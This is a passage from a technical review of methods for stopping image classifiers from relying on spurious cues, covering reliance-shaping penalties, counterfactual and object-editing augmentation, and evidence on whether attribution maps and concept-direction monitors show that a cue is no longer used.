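In November 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire extended this approach to perfectly confounded data. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models and announced the method on 5 November, according to Booth (2026), in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. In the paper, Fel and colleagues call it reliance shaping. It adds the average of a squared measure ν to the loss:

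ω = mean of ν(z, v)²

They tested seven choices of ν, of which four show the main differences:

- **Gradient:** the slope of the class score along v, as in RR-ClArC.
- **Gradient times input:** that slope multiplied by v · z, the amount of the cue in the image.
- **Noise:** the change in the score after a random shift along v, with variance σ².
- **Shuffle:** the change in the score after replacing the image's amount of the cue with another image's.

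The table applies them to the head with output 2a + 3b, assuming that half the pictures have b = 0.2, half have b = 1.2, and σ = 0.5.

| Measure | ν | Average of ν² | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient times input | 3b | 9 · mean(b²) | 6.66 |
| Noise | 3 × random shift | 9σ² | 2.25 |
| Shuffle | 3 × (other image's b − b) | 18 · var(b) | 4.5 |

For a linear head with weights w, each penalty is (w · v)² times a positive constant, so it is zero exactly when the head ignores the cue. Fel and colleagues prove that, for fixed activations, if some head achieves the lowest possible task loss without using the cue, then every head that minimises the total loss also has the lowest task loss and ignores the cue, for any positive λ. This is because the cue-free head has zero penalty, so its total loss equals the lowest possible task loss, and any head with a higher task loss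 or a nonzero penalty has a higher total loss.

The condition fails in the structural case, where avoiding the cue reduces accuracy. The result also describes the best solution, which finite training may not reach.

Penalising the gradient of the score rather than the gradient of the loss matters. With squared error as the task loss, the gradient of the loss is the prediction error times the gradient of the score. If a head that uses only the background fits every training image exactly, its prediction errors are all zero, so a penalty on the loss gradient would also be zero and would leave the head unchanged.

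The four measures can give different results when the head is non-linear. In the earlier example, where the output is 3c² − 2c³, both gradient measures are zero on images with c = 0 or c = 1. If half the images have c = 0 and half have c = 1, shuffling changes c in half the cases. Each change moves the output by 1, so the average squared change is 0.5. The shuffle measure detects this reliance because it compares the output at values the cue actually takes.

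### Waterbirds with perfect confounding

Fel and colleagues trained on their 2,066 perfectly confounded birds and estimated the background direction from the 64 birds shown on both backgrounds:

δ = mean(z on water − z on land), v = δ / ‖δ‖

Subtracting two pictures of the same bird largely cancels the bird's contribution, so the direction mostly reflects the background.

The experiments used DINOv2, which represents each picture with 384 activations, in three training setups: a frozen encoder with a linear head, a frozen encoder with a three-layer head, and a model with every layer trainable. The test set contained 256 new birds on both backgrounds, with 128 pictures in each group. Results are averages over three seeds.

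With every layer trainable, penalising the final activations raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) from 51.6% under standard training to between 93% and 97.7%. With a frozen encoder, all seven penalties gave a WGA above 95% with the linear head and above 94% with the three-layer head. When Fel and colleagues instead applied the penalty at the network's ninth block, with every layer trainable, WGA ranged from 85.9% with gradient times input to 93.8% with shuffle.

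The gain over standard training is far too large to be due to chance. The differences between the penalties are less certain, because with 128 pictures per group, the gap between 93% and 97.7% is only six pictures.

If the encoder is trainable, it can begin to represent the background along a new direction during training, where the old penalty has no effect. RR-ClArC avoids this problem by freezing layers. Fel and colleagues instead recomputed the direction from the same 64 birds every 100 steps. In a separate experiment with gradient times input, they recomputed it every 50 steps, and WGA rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they recomputed it only every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew back between updates, and accuracy went longer without improving.

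This is strong evidence that a penalty can settle a choice the labels leave open. But the information needed to settle it comes from the 64 pairs of pictures, which standard training did not have. The gap of more than 40 points therefore measures the combined benefit of the pairs and the penalty.

With a frozen encoder, projecting the background out, which is an erasure method, gave about the same accuracy as the penalties. This suggests that most of the gain there comes from knowing the direction, and little from the choice of penalty. With every layer trainable and the correction applied at the ninth block, the penalties did better than projection, so the choice matters more in that setting. The methods also differed in how well the original monitor could still detect the background afterwards.

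The validation set was also balanced, with 256 birds on both backgrounds, so Fel and colleagues had further information about the cue when they chose settings such as λ. A developer with only confounded pictures would have neither the pairs nor this validation set. They could make both for birds by cutting and pasting, but would find it harder to obtain X-rays of the same patient's collapsed lung with and without a drain.

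### Which direction works best

The pairs are useful only if the estimated direction matches how the activations change with the background. With a frozen encoder and the penalty on gradient times input, the difference of means gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, while a direction from a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced images gave about 80%. Fel and colleagues used the same penalty strength for every direction, so tuning it separately for each one might close part of this gap.

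They also compared a whole family of directions. For a unit direction v, let R² be the squared correlation between v · z and the cue label, and let V be the variance of the activations along v. The family consists of the directions that maximise

R²(v) · V(v)^γ

With γ = 0, only the correlation counts, which gives the best linear detector of the cue. A very large γ gives the direction in which the activations vary most, whether or not the cue causes that variation. Setting γ = 1 gives the difference of means, Δ, which is the mean activation with the cue minus the mean without it. This is because, when half the images have the cue, R² · V = (v · Δ)² / 4, which is largest when v points along Δ.

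Worst-group accuracy was only about 61% to 63% at γ = 0, rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell again for larger values. A probe can detect the background accurately along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. If that direction is penalised, the head can still use the background along directions with more variation, which it was more likely to use anyway.

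Dreyer and colleagues had found the same result with RR-ClArC. Pattern vectors, which point along the difference of means, gave higher accuracy on images with the cue than vectors from support vector machines and other regression methods.

### Rules that depend on the image

A penalty need not apply to every image. Fel and colleagues also switched it on only when a particular feature was present:

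ω = mean of Σ_k 1(z_k > 0) · ν(z, v_k)²

The factor 1(z_k > 0) is 1 when context k appears in the image and 0 otherwise, and v_k is the direction the model should ignore in that context. Both come from the features of a sparse autoencoder, so nobody has to annotate individual images.

They demonstrated this on ImageNet pictures of English springers, a breed of spaniel. The rule was to rely on the tongue when it is visible and on the ears otherwise. They trained network heads on the frozen activations of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. In the attribution maps, the original network head's response was spread over the dog's head. After correction, the response concentrated on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it wasn't.

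Attribution maps alone would be weak evidence, so Fel and colleagues also masked parts of the images. For pictures of golf balls, one head was trained to rely on the tee if there is one and on the ball otherwise. In pictures with a tee, masking the tee lowered this head's class score by about 27%, and masking the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a second head, trained to rely on the ball, masking the ball lowered the score by about 50%, and masking the tee didn't lower it. The two heads behaved alike in pictures without a tee.

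Another rule, meant to make the model rely on a watermark when one was present, also worked. Masking the watermark lowered the score by about 33%, while masking the ball lowered it by about 6%. The method can therefore make a model rely on a spurious cue as readily as it can remove that reliance, so the outcome depends on whether a person has specified the right rule.

These tests measured changes in the class score on a few ImageNet classes. They show that the penalties changed which regions the heads relied on, but not whether the rules improve accuracy when a cue is misleading.

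### Chest X-rays and cues found by a language model

All of these methods need someone to name the cue. Fel and colleagues tried using a language model to do this. They tested the approach on 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert, one per patient. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and the other half showed neither. RAD-DINO, a frozen chest X-ray network, produced the activations, and a linear head classified them.

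The search for cues had four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the activations, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes of training image.
2. For each feature, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 saw the five X-rays that activated it most, with the responsible regions highlighted. It scored how likely the feature was to be spurious, from 0 to 10, and they kept features with a score of at least 8.
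3. They ranked a separate pool of 600 X-rays by how strongly the kept features responded. Within each class, they treated the top 40% as having the cue and the bottom 40% as lacking it, and discarded the rest.
4. They paired images from the top and bottom, and computed the average difference in activations. They then added further directions in which the pairs' differences varied most, and penalised all of these directions together.

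They ran the search with two prompts. In the first, they told the language model that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data had a drain, and asked for features that marked tubes or lines. This yielded 24 features. In the second, they asked for features that marked any cue that was not itself evidence of the disease. This yielded 38, including features for drains, electrode leads, printed text and image borders. The second prompt didn't mention drains, but it listed medical devices, borders and text as possible cues.

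Both searches found directions that represent the drain. Fel and colleagues computed a reference direction from drain labels, and about 98% of its length lay in the space spanned by the eight directions from either search. For eight random directions in the 768-dimensional activation space, the figure would be about 10%.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% when the same head was trained on data with equally sized groups. Penalising the single direction computed from drain labels closed most of this gap. Several penalties reached at least 56.0% when applied to the larger sets of directions from the language model. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains differ in position and angle, or because the language model's sets also included directions for other cues.

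Fel and colleagues describe this discovery of cues as autonomous, and they calculated these directions without drain labels. But they had used drain labels to assemble the pool of 600, which contained 150 patients for each combination of lung and drain. The third step depends on this balance. Of the 300 patients with a collapsed lung, 150 had a drain, so if the features detected drains perfectly, the 120 highest-ranked patients would all have one and the 120 lowest-ranked would have none.

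In a pool as confounded as the training set, all 300 patients with a collapsed lung would have a drain. The top and bottom of the ranking would then both contain only patients with drains, so the difference between them would reflect something else, such as how visible the drain is. Comparing patients with and without a collapsed lung would not isolate the drain either, because the difference would include the collapsed lung itself. The language model can replace the person who names the cue, but the method still needs images in which only the cue or only the disease is present.

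Choosing the settings also required drain labels. Fel and colleagues selected every setting, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy (WGA) on a validation set of 100 patients, 25 in each group.

The test groups also contained 25 patients, so the 56.0% has a standard error of about 10 points. A method that scores 8 points higher has classified two more patients correctly. The data therefore support an improvement over standard training more clearly than any advantage over training on equal groups.

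Even the balanced head scored only slightly above 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, in its worst group. Apparently, a linear head on these activations could not reliably recognise a collapsed lung, regardless of what it learned about drains. Penalising the drain's direction can stop such a head from using the drain, but it cannot enable the head to recognise a collapsed lung.

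## How can a second network supply corrective images?

Penalising a concept direction requires images in which the cue varies but the core feature does not. Such images can be hard to find, but a second network can make them. The methods below use the monitor to edit the training images, then train the classifier on the edited images with an ordinary loss on their labels.

### A lens that removes easy cues

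In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) placed a small image-to-image network, called a lens, in front of the classifier. The lens learns to edit each training image so that the classifier mislabels it, while the classifier learns to label the edited image correctly. If the lens can make only small, simple edits, it misleads the classifier most effectively by removing a compact feature that the classifier relies on, such as a logo.

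The lens has two parts. An attention network produces a map A with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and a replacement network produces a new image R. The edited version of image I is

I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I

Where A is 0, the original pixel stays, and where A is 1, the replacement takes over.

Training uses two losses. The first is cross-entropy, L_CE, which the classifier lowers and the lens raises. The second applies only to the lens and limits how much it changes:

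L_repr = max(ρ, mean of A) − ρ

The lens therefore minimises λ · L_repr − L_CE. ρ is the share of the image that the lens may change without penalty. With ρ = 2.5% and λ = 15, changing 4% of an image incurs a penalty of 15 × (0.04 − 0.025) = 0.225. Changing the extra 1.5% lowers the lens's loss only if it raises the cross-entropy by more than 0.225.

A lens with too much capacity could paint over the bird as well as the logo, leaving the classifier nothing to learn from. Müller and colleagues therefore made the attention network smaller than the replacement network, so that it could locate only simple features. This assumes that the cue is simpler and smaller than the core feature. If a diagnosis depends on a small lesion, the same lens might remove the lesion.

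The two networks also tended to oscillate. Once the lens removed a cue, the classifier stopped using it, so the lens stopped removing it. To reduce this oscillation, the researchers also trained the classifier on the unedited images.

The lens was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on greyscale photographs of geese and pelicans. Cues that revealed the class were added to the training images but not to the test images. The table gives mean accuracy over three runs.

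| Cue in the training images | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, colour of a dot | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, position of a dot | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans, none | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, text across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens worked well on the compact cues and much less well on the text that covered the whole image. But these tests only removed the cue. Because the unedited copies stayed in training, the classifier may still have used a dot when there was one. Testing it on images with a misleading dot could have revealed that.

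The best value of ρ was also close to the share of the image that the dot covered. The researchers found this value using validation images without the cue. A developer who doesn't know the cue would not have such images. The researchers had none for their chest X-rays, so they relied on Grad-CAM maps, where the highlighted area shifted from text in the corners towards the lungs. They left cues such as backgrounds and lighting to future work.

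### Editing an image until the answer changes

Some cues, such as size, have no location in the image. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, studied a classifier that sorts ovarian follicles in rat tissue into "primordial" and "growing". It should rely on the layers of granulosa cells around the egg cell. LRP maps suggested that it relied on something else but did not show what. When the researchers edited images until the classifier changed its answer, the follicles became larger or smaller, which revealed that the cue was size.

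Their correction, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses such counterfactual images as training data:

1. The program picks an image and a target class that differs from its label.
2. An image editor changes the image until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
3. A teacher, either a person or another model, compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
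4. If it has not, the edited image keeps its old label and joins the training set.
5. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the program can then repeat the procedure.

Delzer and Bender give an example with CelebA portraits. A classifier is meant to recognise smiles, but a watermark in the corner is bold on most smiling faces and faint on most others. The program starts with an unsmiling face that has a faint watermark, and the target class is "smiling". The editor makes the watermark bolder without changing the mouth, and the classifier's prediction changes to "smiling". The teacher still labels the face as not smiling, so the program adds the picture to the training set as an unsmiling face with a bold watermark.

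The original training set contained only eight such faces, compared with 392 unsmiling faces with a faint watermark. If the editor made one copy of each of those 392 and changed only the watermark, the rare group would grow to 400. The classifier would also currently get each new picture wrong, because the editor stops only after the classifier's answer has changed.

The 2023 version also added edits that changed the true class, labelled with the new class. Delzer and Bender discard these edits because they mostly add to groups that are already large. The editor usually has to make the watermark bolder to change a biased classifier's prediction, so an edit that also adds a smile produces yet another smiling face with a bold watermark.

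The editor needs a model of what realistic images look like, because following the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels alone often produces an adversarial example, in which changes too faint for people to notice alter the classifier's answer. Such an edit would not show a teacher which feature the classifier uses.

The first version of CFKD used a normalising flow, a network that converts images into codes and back, and edited the codes. Later versions use the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) introduced. SCE relies on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which makes adversarial edits less likely, and keeps each edit small. It can also reveal several cues from one image by locking the features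 it has already changed, so that the next edit has to change something else.

### Why it can work under perfect confounding

Retraining on equal groups requires some images in which the cue and the label disagree. CFKD can create them, which is like adding a labelled picture of a cow in the desert to a collection where every cow is on grass.

Bender and colleagues tested this in 2023 on portraits where the label was blond hair and the cue was a watermark, a change in brightness or a colour cast. When the cue perfectly predicted the label in training, uncorrected classifiers scored as low as 50% on a balanced test set, no better than guessing. CFKD raised accuracy closer to the 91% achieved by the teacher, a network trained on data in which hair colour and the cue were unrelated.

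The teacher's judgements supply the information that the original labels lack. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* by using a teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the edited images did not help without correct judgements about them.

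### Feedback accuracy

Ordinary validation accuracy can favour a biased classifier, and CFKD has no cue labels from which to compute average group accuracy (AGA). It therefore selects models by feedback accuracy:

feedback accuracy = edits that changed the true class / all edits

The program makes these edits on validation images, and the teacher judges them. Suppose that 30 of 200 edited faces gained or lost a smile and the other 170 changed only in their watermark. Feedback accuracy is then 15%. As the classifier comes to rely on the mouth, the editor has to change the mouth to change the classifier's answer, so feedback accuracy rises.

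In a perfectly confounded experiment with brightness as the cue, Bender and colleagues found in 2023 that feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on unconfounded images, while validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction.

Feedback accuracy can still be too high. An edit that adds a smile and also makes the watermark bolder counts as a change of true class, even if the classifier responded only to the watermark. An editor that rarely alters the cue also produces few edits that expose it.

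### What the editor and the teacher have to get right

CFKD depends heavily on the editor. In 2025, Bender and colleagues ran it with SCE and three other diffusion-based editors, using 1,000 images in which the cue and label had a correlation of 0.96. The table gives AGA on the test images. In Squares, a synthetic dataset, the core feature is the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background.

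| Dataset | No correction | SCE | FastDiME | ACE | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 94.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Smiling, watermark cue | 51.4% | 79.6% | 60.6% | 79.4% | 62.1% |
| Camelyon17, hospital cue | 55.3% | 78.7% | 50.8% | 55.3% | 48.4% |

ACE did as well as SCE when the cue was a small watermark, but had no effect when the cue covered the whole background or coloured the tissue. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures partly to a bias towards features that cover few pixels. Other editors failed to converge or produced edits that were too similar to one another.

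The editor's generator can also inherit the bias in the data. Delzer and Bender trained their diffusion model on the same confounded images as the classifier. When the confounding is perfect, those images include no unsmiling face with a bold watermark. The model can still produce one if it can alter the watermark without redrawing the mouth, which is plausible for a mark in the corner. When the cue and the core feature are harder to separate, the generator may change both together, and the edit will not help.

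The teacher has to be right about the cases that are rare in the data. For example, only 117 of the 1,507 follicle images show small growing follicles, and an expert who judged partly by size would pass the same bias on to the classifier. Most of the experiments avoided this problem by using a teacher network trained on unconfounded data. But Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that anyone with such data should simply train the classifier on it.

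Some evidence suggests that people can act as the teacher. On Squares, a human teacher improved the classifier, though less than the network teacher did. On the follicles, people judged three rounds of 100 edits. Afterwards, the editor tended to change the classifier's answer by removing granulosa cells, whereas before it had changed the follicle's size. The 2023 paper also proposed clustering similar edits, as SpRAy does with attribution maps, so that an expert can reject a whole cluster at once.

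CFKD was the most consistently effective method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, but it also required the most computation. They made four edits for every training and validation image and stopped after one round. More classes would require more computation, because each edit covers only one change of class, and with ten classes every image has nine possible targets.

### Removing and inserting objects

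When the cue is an object, a program can cut it out or paste it in without a generative model. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) did this with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. A standard classifier detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with a person, but only 41.2% in pictures without one. Hiding the people in pictures that showed both a person and a racket changed the prediction for "tennis racket" 63% of the time.

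Their method, SPIRE, runs this test on about 2,700 pairs of objects. It found 29 pairs in which hiding one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. One pair was toothbrush and person. People were no more common in pictures with toothbrushes than in other pictures, so counting how often objects appear together would have missed this pair. A person still has to decide which of the patterns are spurious.

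SPIRE then adds edited copies so that the two objects appear independently of each other. The table shows its calculation for 200 training images, where 90% of the images with a person also show a racket.

| Picture shows | Original | Added by removing an object | Added by inserting an object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
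| Person only | 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Removing an object leaves a grey box. If SPIRE removed only people, every picture with a grey box would contain a racket, and the box could become a new cue. As a safeguard, half the pictures with a grey box in the table contain a racket, and so do half the pictures with an inserted object. This safeguard fails when the two objects rarely appear together in the original images, because SPIRE then balances the groups by adding pictures with both objects and pictures with neither. As a result, every picture with an inserted object contains a racket and none with a grey box does.

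Plumb and colleagues tested these models only on unedited photographs, so a model could not score well by recognising the edits. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with an object above those without it. Across the 29 pairs, average precision on balanced groups rose only from 46.2% to 47.3%. The gap in detection between pictures with and without the second object shrank by about 14%. On UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual settings, average precision rose from 38.9% to 41.3% without further training.

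The gain was much larger when the task was to distinguish runways from streets and the cue was an aeroplane. Average precision on balanced groups rose from 48.9% to 83.2%.

### Generated backgrounds

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, made two kinds of edited image, using boxes or outlines to locate the object. The first kind keeps the object and its label but replaces the background. The second removes the object, fills the gap and trains the classifier not to give the old label y, with the loss

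L = −log(1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to y. If it is 88% sure that an empty lake shows a waterbird, the loss is 2.12. At 10%, the loss is only 0.11.

The table shows their results on Waterbirds, separately for test pictures in which the bird matches the background and those in which it doesn't.

| Training images | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 98.4% | 76.1% |
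| Bird removed, gap filled with shuffled pixels | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Bird removed, gap filled by a generative network | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Background replaced with noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Generative filling and noise backgrounds | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Shuffled pixels made the mismatched results worse, perhaps because the classifier could learn to recognise the artificial patch. With a natural filling, the classifier could learn only from the background. Adding a gradient penalty to the combination in the last row raised mismatched accuracy slightly further, to 90.6%.

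The corrective images that most improve accuracy may not be the ones that most reduce reliance on the background. On ImageNet-9, replacing backgrounds with shuffled pixels gave higher accuracy than removing objects with the generative network. It improved accuracy even on ordinary photographs, probably because the classifier saw more pictures of the objects. Chang and colleagues therefore gave each object the background of a particular wrong class and measured how much that class's probability rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points after standard training, 9.2 after training with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 after training with objects removed.

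Gains were smaller on photographs from wildlife cameras at locations not in the training data. AUC was 0.702 with standard training and at most 0.719 with either kind of edit alone. It reached 0.740 when the researchers filled the gaps with tiles of background and added a gradient penalty.

*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate corrective images without hand-drawn boxes. The method starts with training images that a standard classifier gets wrong, such as a dog on a bed that it labels "cat". Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, marks the region that led to the wrong answer, here the bed. The image generator Stable Diffusion then keeps that region and redraws the rest from the true label, producing a new picture of a dog with a bed.

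This raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds and from 62.2% to 75.3% on MetaShift, a set of 1,664 cat and dog pictures. Redrawing whole images without the map gave only 73.5% and 68.8%, so the map helped. The paper gives the CelebA gain as 24 points in its table but 9.7 in its text. The method also needs mistakes to start from. The standard Waterbirds models that Sagawa and colleagues trained would have provided none, because they classified every training image correctly.

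### Edits judged by a vision-language model

Chen, Weissl and Stocco automated the teacher as well in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (January 2026). Their system, Detect, uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control a single visible attribute. Detect changes one setting at a time and records the changes that lower the classifier's score by more than 40%. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then judges whether each change altered the feature that defines the class.

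For a classifier that detects glasses, removing the glasses is a relevant change, but raising the eyebrows is not. Pictures with irrelevant changes keep their old label. Detect pushes the relevant changes further until the classifier's prediction flips, and the vision-language model labels the resulting pictures.

Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on a mixture of 80% CelebA photographs and 20% generated pictures. Accuracy on held-out generated pictures rose from 0.935 to 1.000. But these came from the same generator as the corrective images, and the same vision-language model had checked their labels. The gain therefore shows that the classifier learned to handle Detect's own edits. On real CelebA photographs, accuracy stayed at 0.997, which left almost no room for improvement. Testing whether the classifier now relies less on eyebrows would require real photographs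 in which the eyebrows suggest the wrong answer.

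## If the monitor no longer reports the cue, has the model stopped using it?

The model may still be using the cue. Attribution maps often improve without accuracy improving, and a concept direction can stop detecting a cue that later layers still use. Models also sometimes stop using a cue that a monitor still detects easily.

### Attribution maps and accuracy

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, set out to show that models with good attribution maps also generalise well. On medical images, they found little evidence for this. They compared standard training and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues with four other ways of using a mask:

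- **Shuffling:** train on images in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order.
- **ActDiff:** show the network the original and the shuffled image, and penalise the distance between their activations.
- **Adversarial training:** train a second network to tell from the activations whether the image was shuffled, and train the classifier to make it fail.
- **GradMask:** penalise the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask.

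They trained ten ResNet-18 networks per method on each of two X-ray tasks. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and the cue was the hospital collection the X-ray came from. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one collection, and in the test set 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differ visibly. In the second task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the cue was whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from the front or the back. This correlation was also 90% in training and reversed in the test set. The masks were boxes that experts drew around signs of pneumonia.

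The researchers scored each map by taking its most highlighted pixels, as many as the mask contains, and dividing the area these pixels share with the mask by the total area the two cover together. A random map scores about 0.05 if the mask covers a tenth of the image. The table gives this score for integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient along a path from an all-zero image to the real one.

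| Training | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffling | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, the standard model's AUC was 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the model followed the reversed cue. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but its maps overlapped less with the experts' boxes than the standard model's did. GradMask improved the overlap, but its AUC was still no better than guessing. On enlarged hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap. Shuffling had the highest AUC on that task, although its overlap was lower than the standard model's under the two other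 attribution methods tested. Across all the trained networks, those with better overlap did not tend to have higher AUC on either X-ray task.

Maps could also improve when there was nothing to correct. When the researchers removed the correlation between hospital and disease, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48, but AUC hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.94.

One likely reason is that these cues are not confined to one part of the picture. Beam direction changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, so a network can rely on pixels inside the box and still use the cue. On synthetic pictures where the cue was a small patch in a bottom corner, overlap and AUC did rise together. Even there, the networks trained on shuffled images generalised well although their maps still highlighted the corner.

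Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets with large shifts. Their gains also depended on a validation set in which the correlation was reversed. When validation images had the same correlation as the training images and the penalty weight was fixed at 1, ActDiff's AUC on pneumonia was 0.33, compared with 0.37 for standard training.

Chang and colleagues found a similarly weak link on natural images. Across the models they trained on each dataset, they compared accuracy with how well the attribution maps picked out the object. Differences in the maps accounted for 40% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-9 pictures with misleading backgrounds, 16% on wildlife photographs from new camera locations and only 8% on mismatched Waterbirds pictures. The next table shows four of the Waterbirds models. The map score is the average precision with which the map separates bird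 pixels from background pixels.

| Training | Map score, mismatched pictures | Accuracy, mismatched pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 48.8% | 76.1% |
| Strong gradient penalty | 57.7% | 72.4% |
| Bird removed, gap filled by a generative network | 48.4% | 85.6% |
| Generative filling, noise backgrounds and gradient penalty | 50.2% | 90.6% |

The model with the best maps was the least accurate of the four, so choosing a correction by its maps would have meant picking the only one that made the model worse.

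### Does the model use what the map highlights?

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with tests of what affects the model's output. They trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and added a penalty to make the map flip or crop in the same way when the scan is flipped or cropped. The penalty does not use tumour outlines, so the researchers could check the maps against radiologists' outlines afterwards.

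With the penalty, the share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. The most highlighted pixel lay inside the tumour in 36.02% of slices, up from 27.24%. Accuracy was 94.87%, compared with 93.63% for standard training.

The researchers then ran three tests of whether the highlighted pixels matter to the model:

| Test | Standard training | With the penalty | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
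| Insertion: restore the most highlighted pixels first and record the class probability | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion: remove the most highlighted pixels first and record the class probability | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal: remove whole regions, the most highlighted first, and measure the effect on the output | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The first test favours the penalty, the second favours standard training and the third shows no difference. The standard deviations across the five patient splits were 0.04 to 0.07, about as large as the differences, and the researchers used a single random seed. The tests also feed the network partly erased scans, which are unlike anything in its training data, and none of them edits the tumour specifically. The results therefore give no good reason to think that the penalised model relies more on the tumour, but they do not rule it out.

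With this dataset, there is reason to suspect that the penalised network still relies on parts of the scan outside the tumour. Earlier work had shown that a model can predict the tumour type from those parts. For pituitary tumours, the network was 94% accurate even though only about 5% of its attribution fell on the tumour.

### The cue moves to a new direction

Concept directions can also fail as monitors because training the encoder together with the head changes the activations, so the direction that used to indicate the cue may no longer do so. Fel and colleagues distinguish three possible outcomes, in which the encoder represents the cue along a new direction, stops representing it, or represents it in a way that only a nonlinear probe can read.

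They explain the first outcome with a linear model in which a projection P blocks the cue's original direction. Let w be the head's weights, x the amount of the cue in an image and δ the error in the model's output. Training then changes the encoder's weights on the cue at the rate

−P w · mean(δ · x)

The cue therefore returns along P w, the direction the head already reads. It starts to return at the first training step if the errors correlate with the cue.

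As an invented example, suppose the correct output is the sum of a bird signal and a background signal, which vary independently with variance 1. The correction has blocked the activation that carried the background, so the head reads only the other activation, which equals

bird + c · background

At first, c is 0. The model's error is (c − 1) · background, so the gradient of half the squared error with respect to c is c − 1. With a step size of 0.1, c rises to 0.10 after one step and 0.19 after two. A monitor on the blocked activation reads zero throughout.

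If the model can fit the labels without the cue, its remaining errors no longer correlate with the cue, and the push towards the cue disappears. This makes the structural case, where the cue carries information that the core feature lacks, more dangerous than underspecification. The push can still matter under underspecification while the model is learning. On perfectly confounded Waterbirds, penalising a fixed direction raised worst-group accuracy (WGA), but the background direction moved away from the penalised one.

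Re-estimating the direction during training counters this. Fel and colleagues raised WGA from about 85% to about 95% by updating the direction every 50 steps. Each update sharply reduced the background signal in the activations and its effect on the score, but both grew back when the gaps between updates were long. The right interval depends on how fast the encoder can rebuild the signal, and therefore on the learning rate.

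If the cue has moved towards the core feature, removing the re-estimated cue direction would also remove part of that feature. This is the case in the example, where bird and background end up in the same activation. To see whether the cue moves this way in image networks, the researchers measured the cosine between the background direction and the bird direction, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. During training with LEACE, a method that edits the activations as little as possible so that their average is the same with and without the cue, the cosine rose from 0.14 to 0.44 in a ResNet-50 and from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2.

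### The cue disappears from the layer

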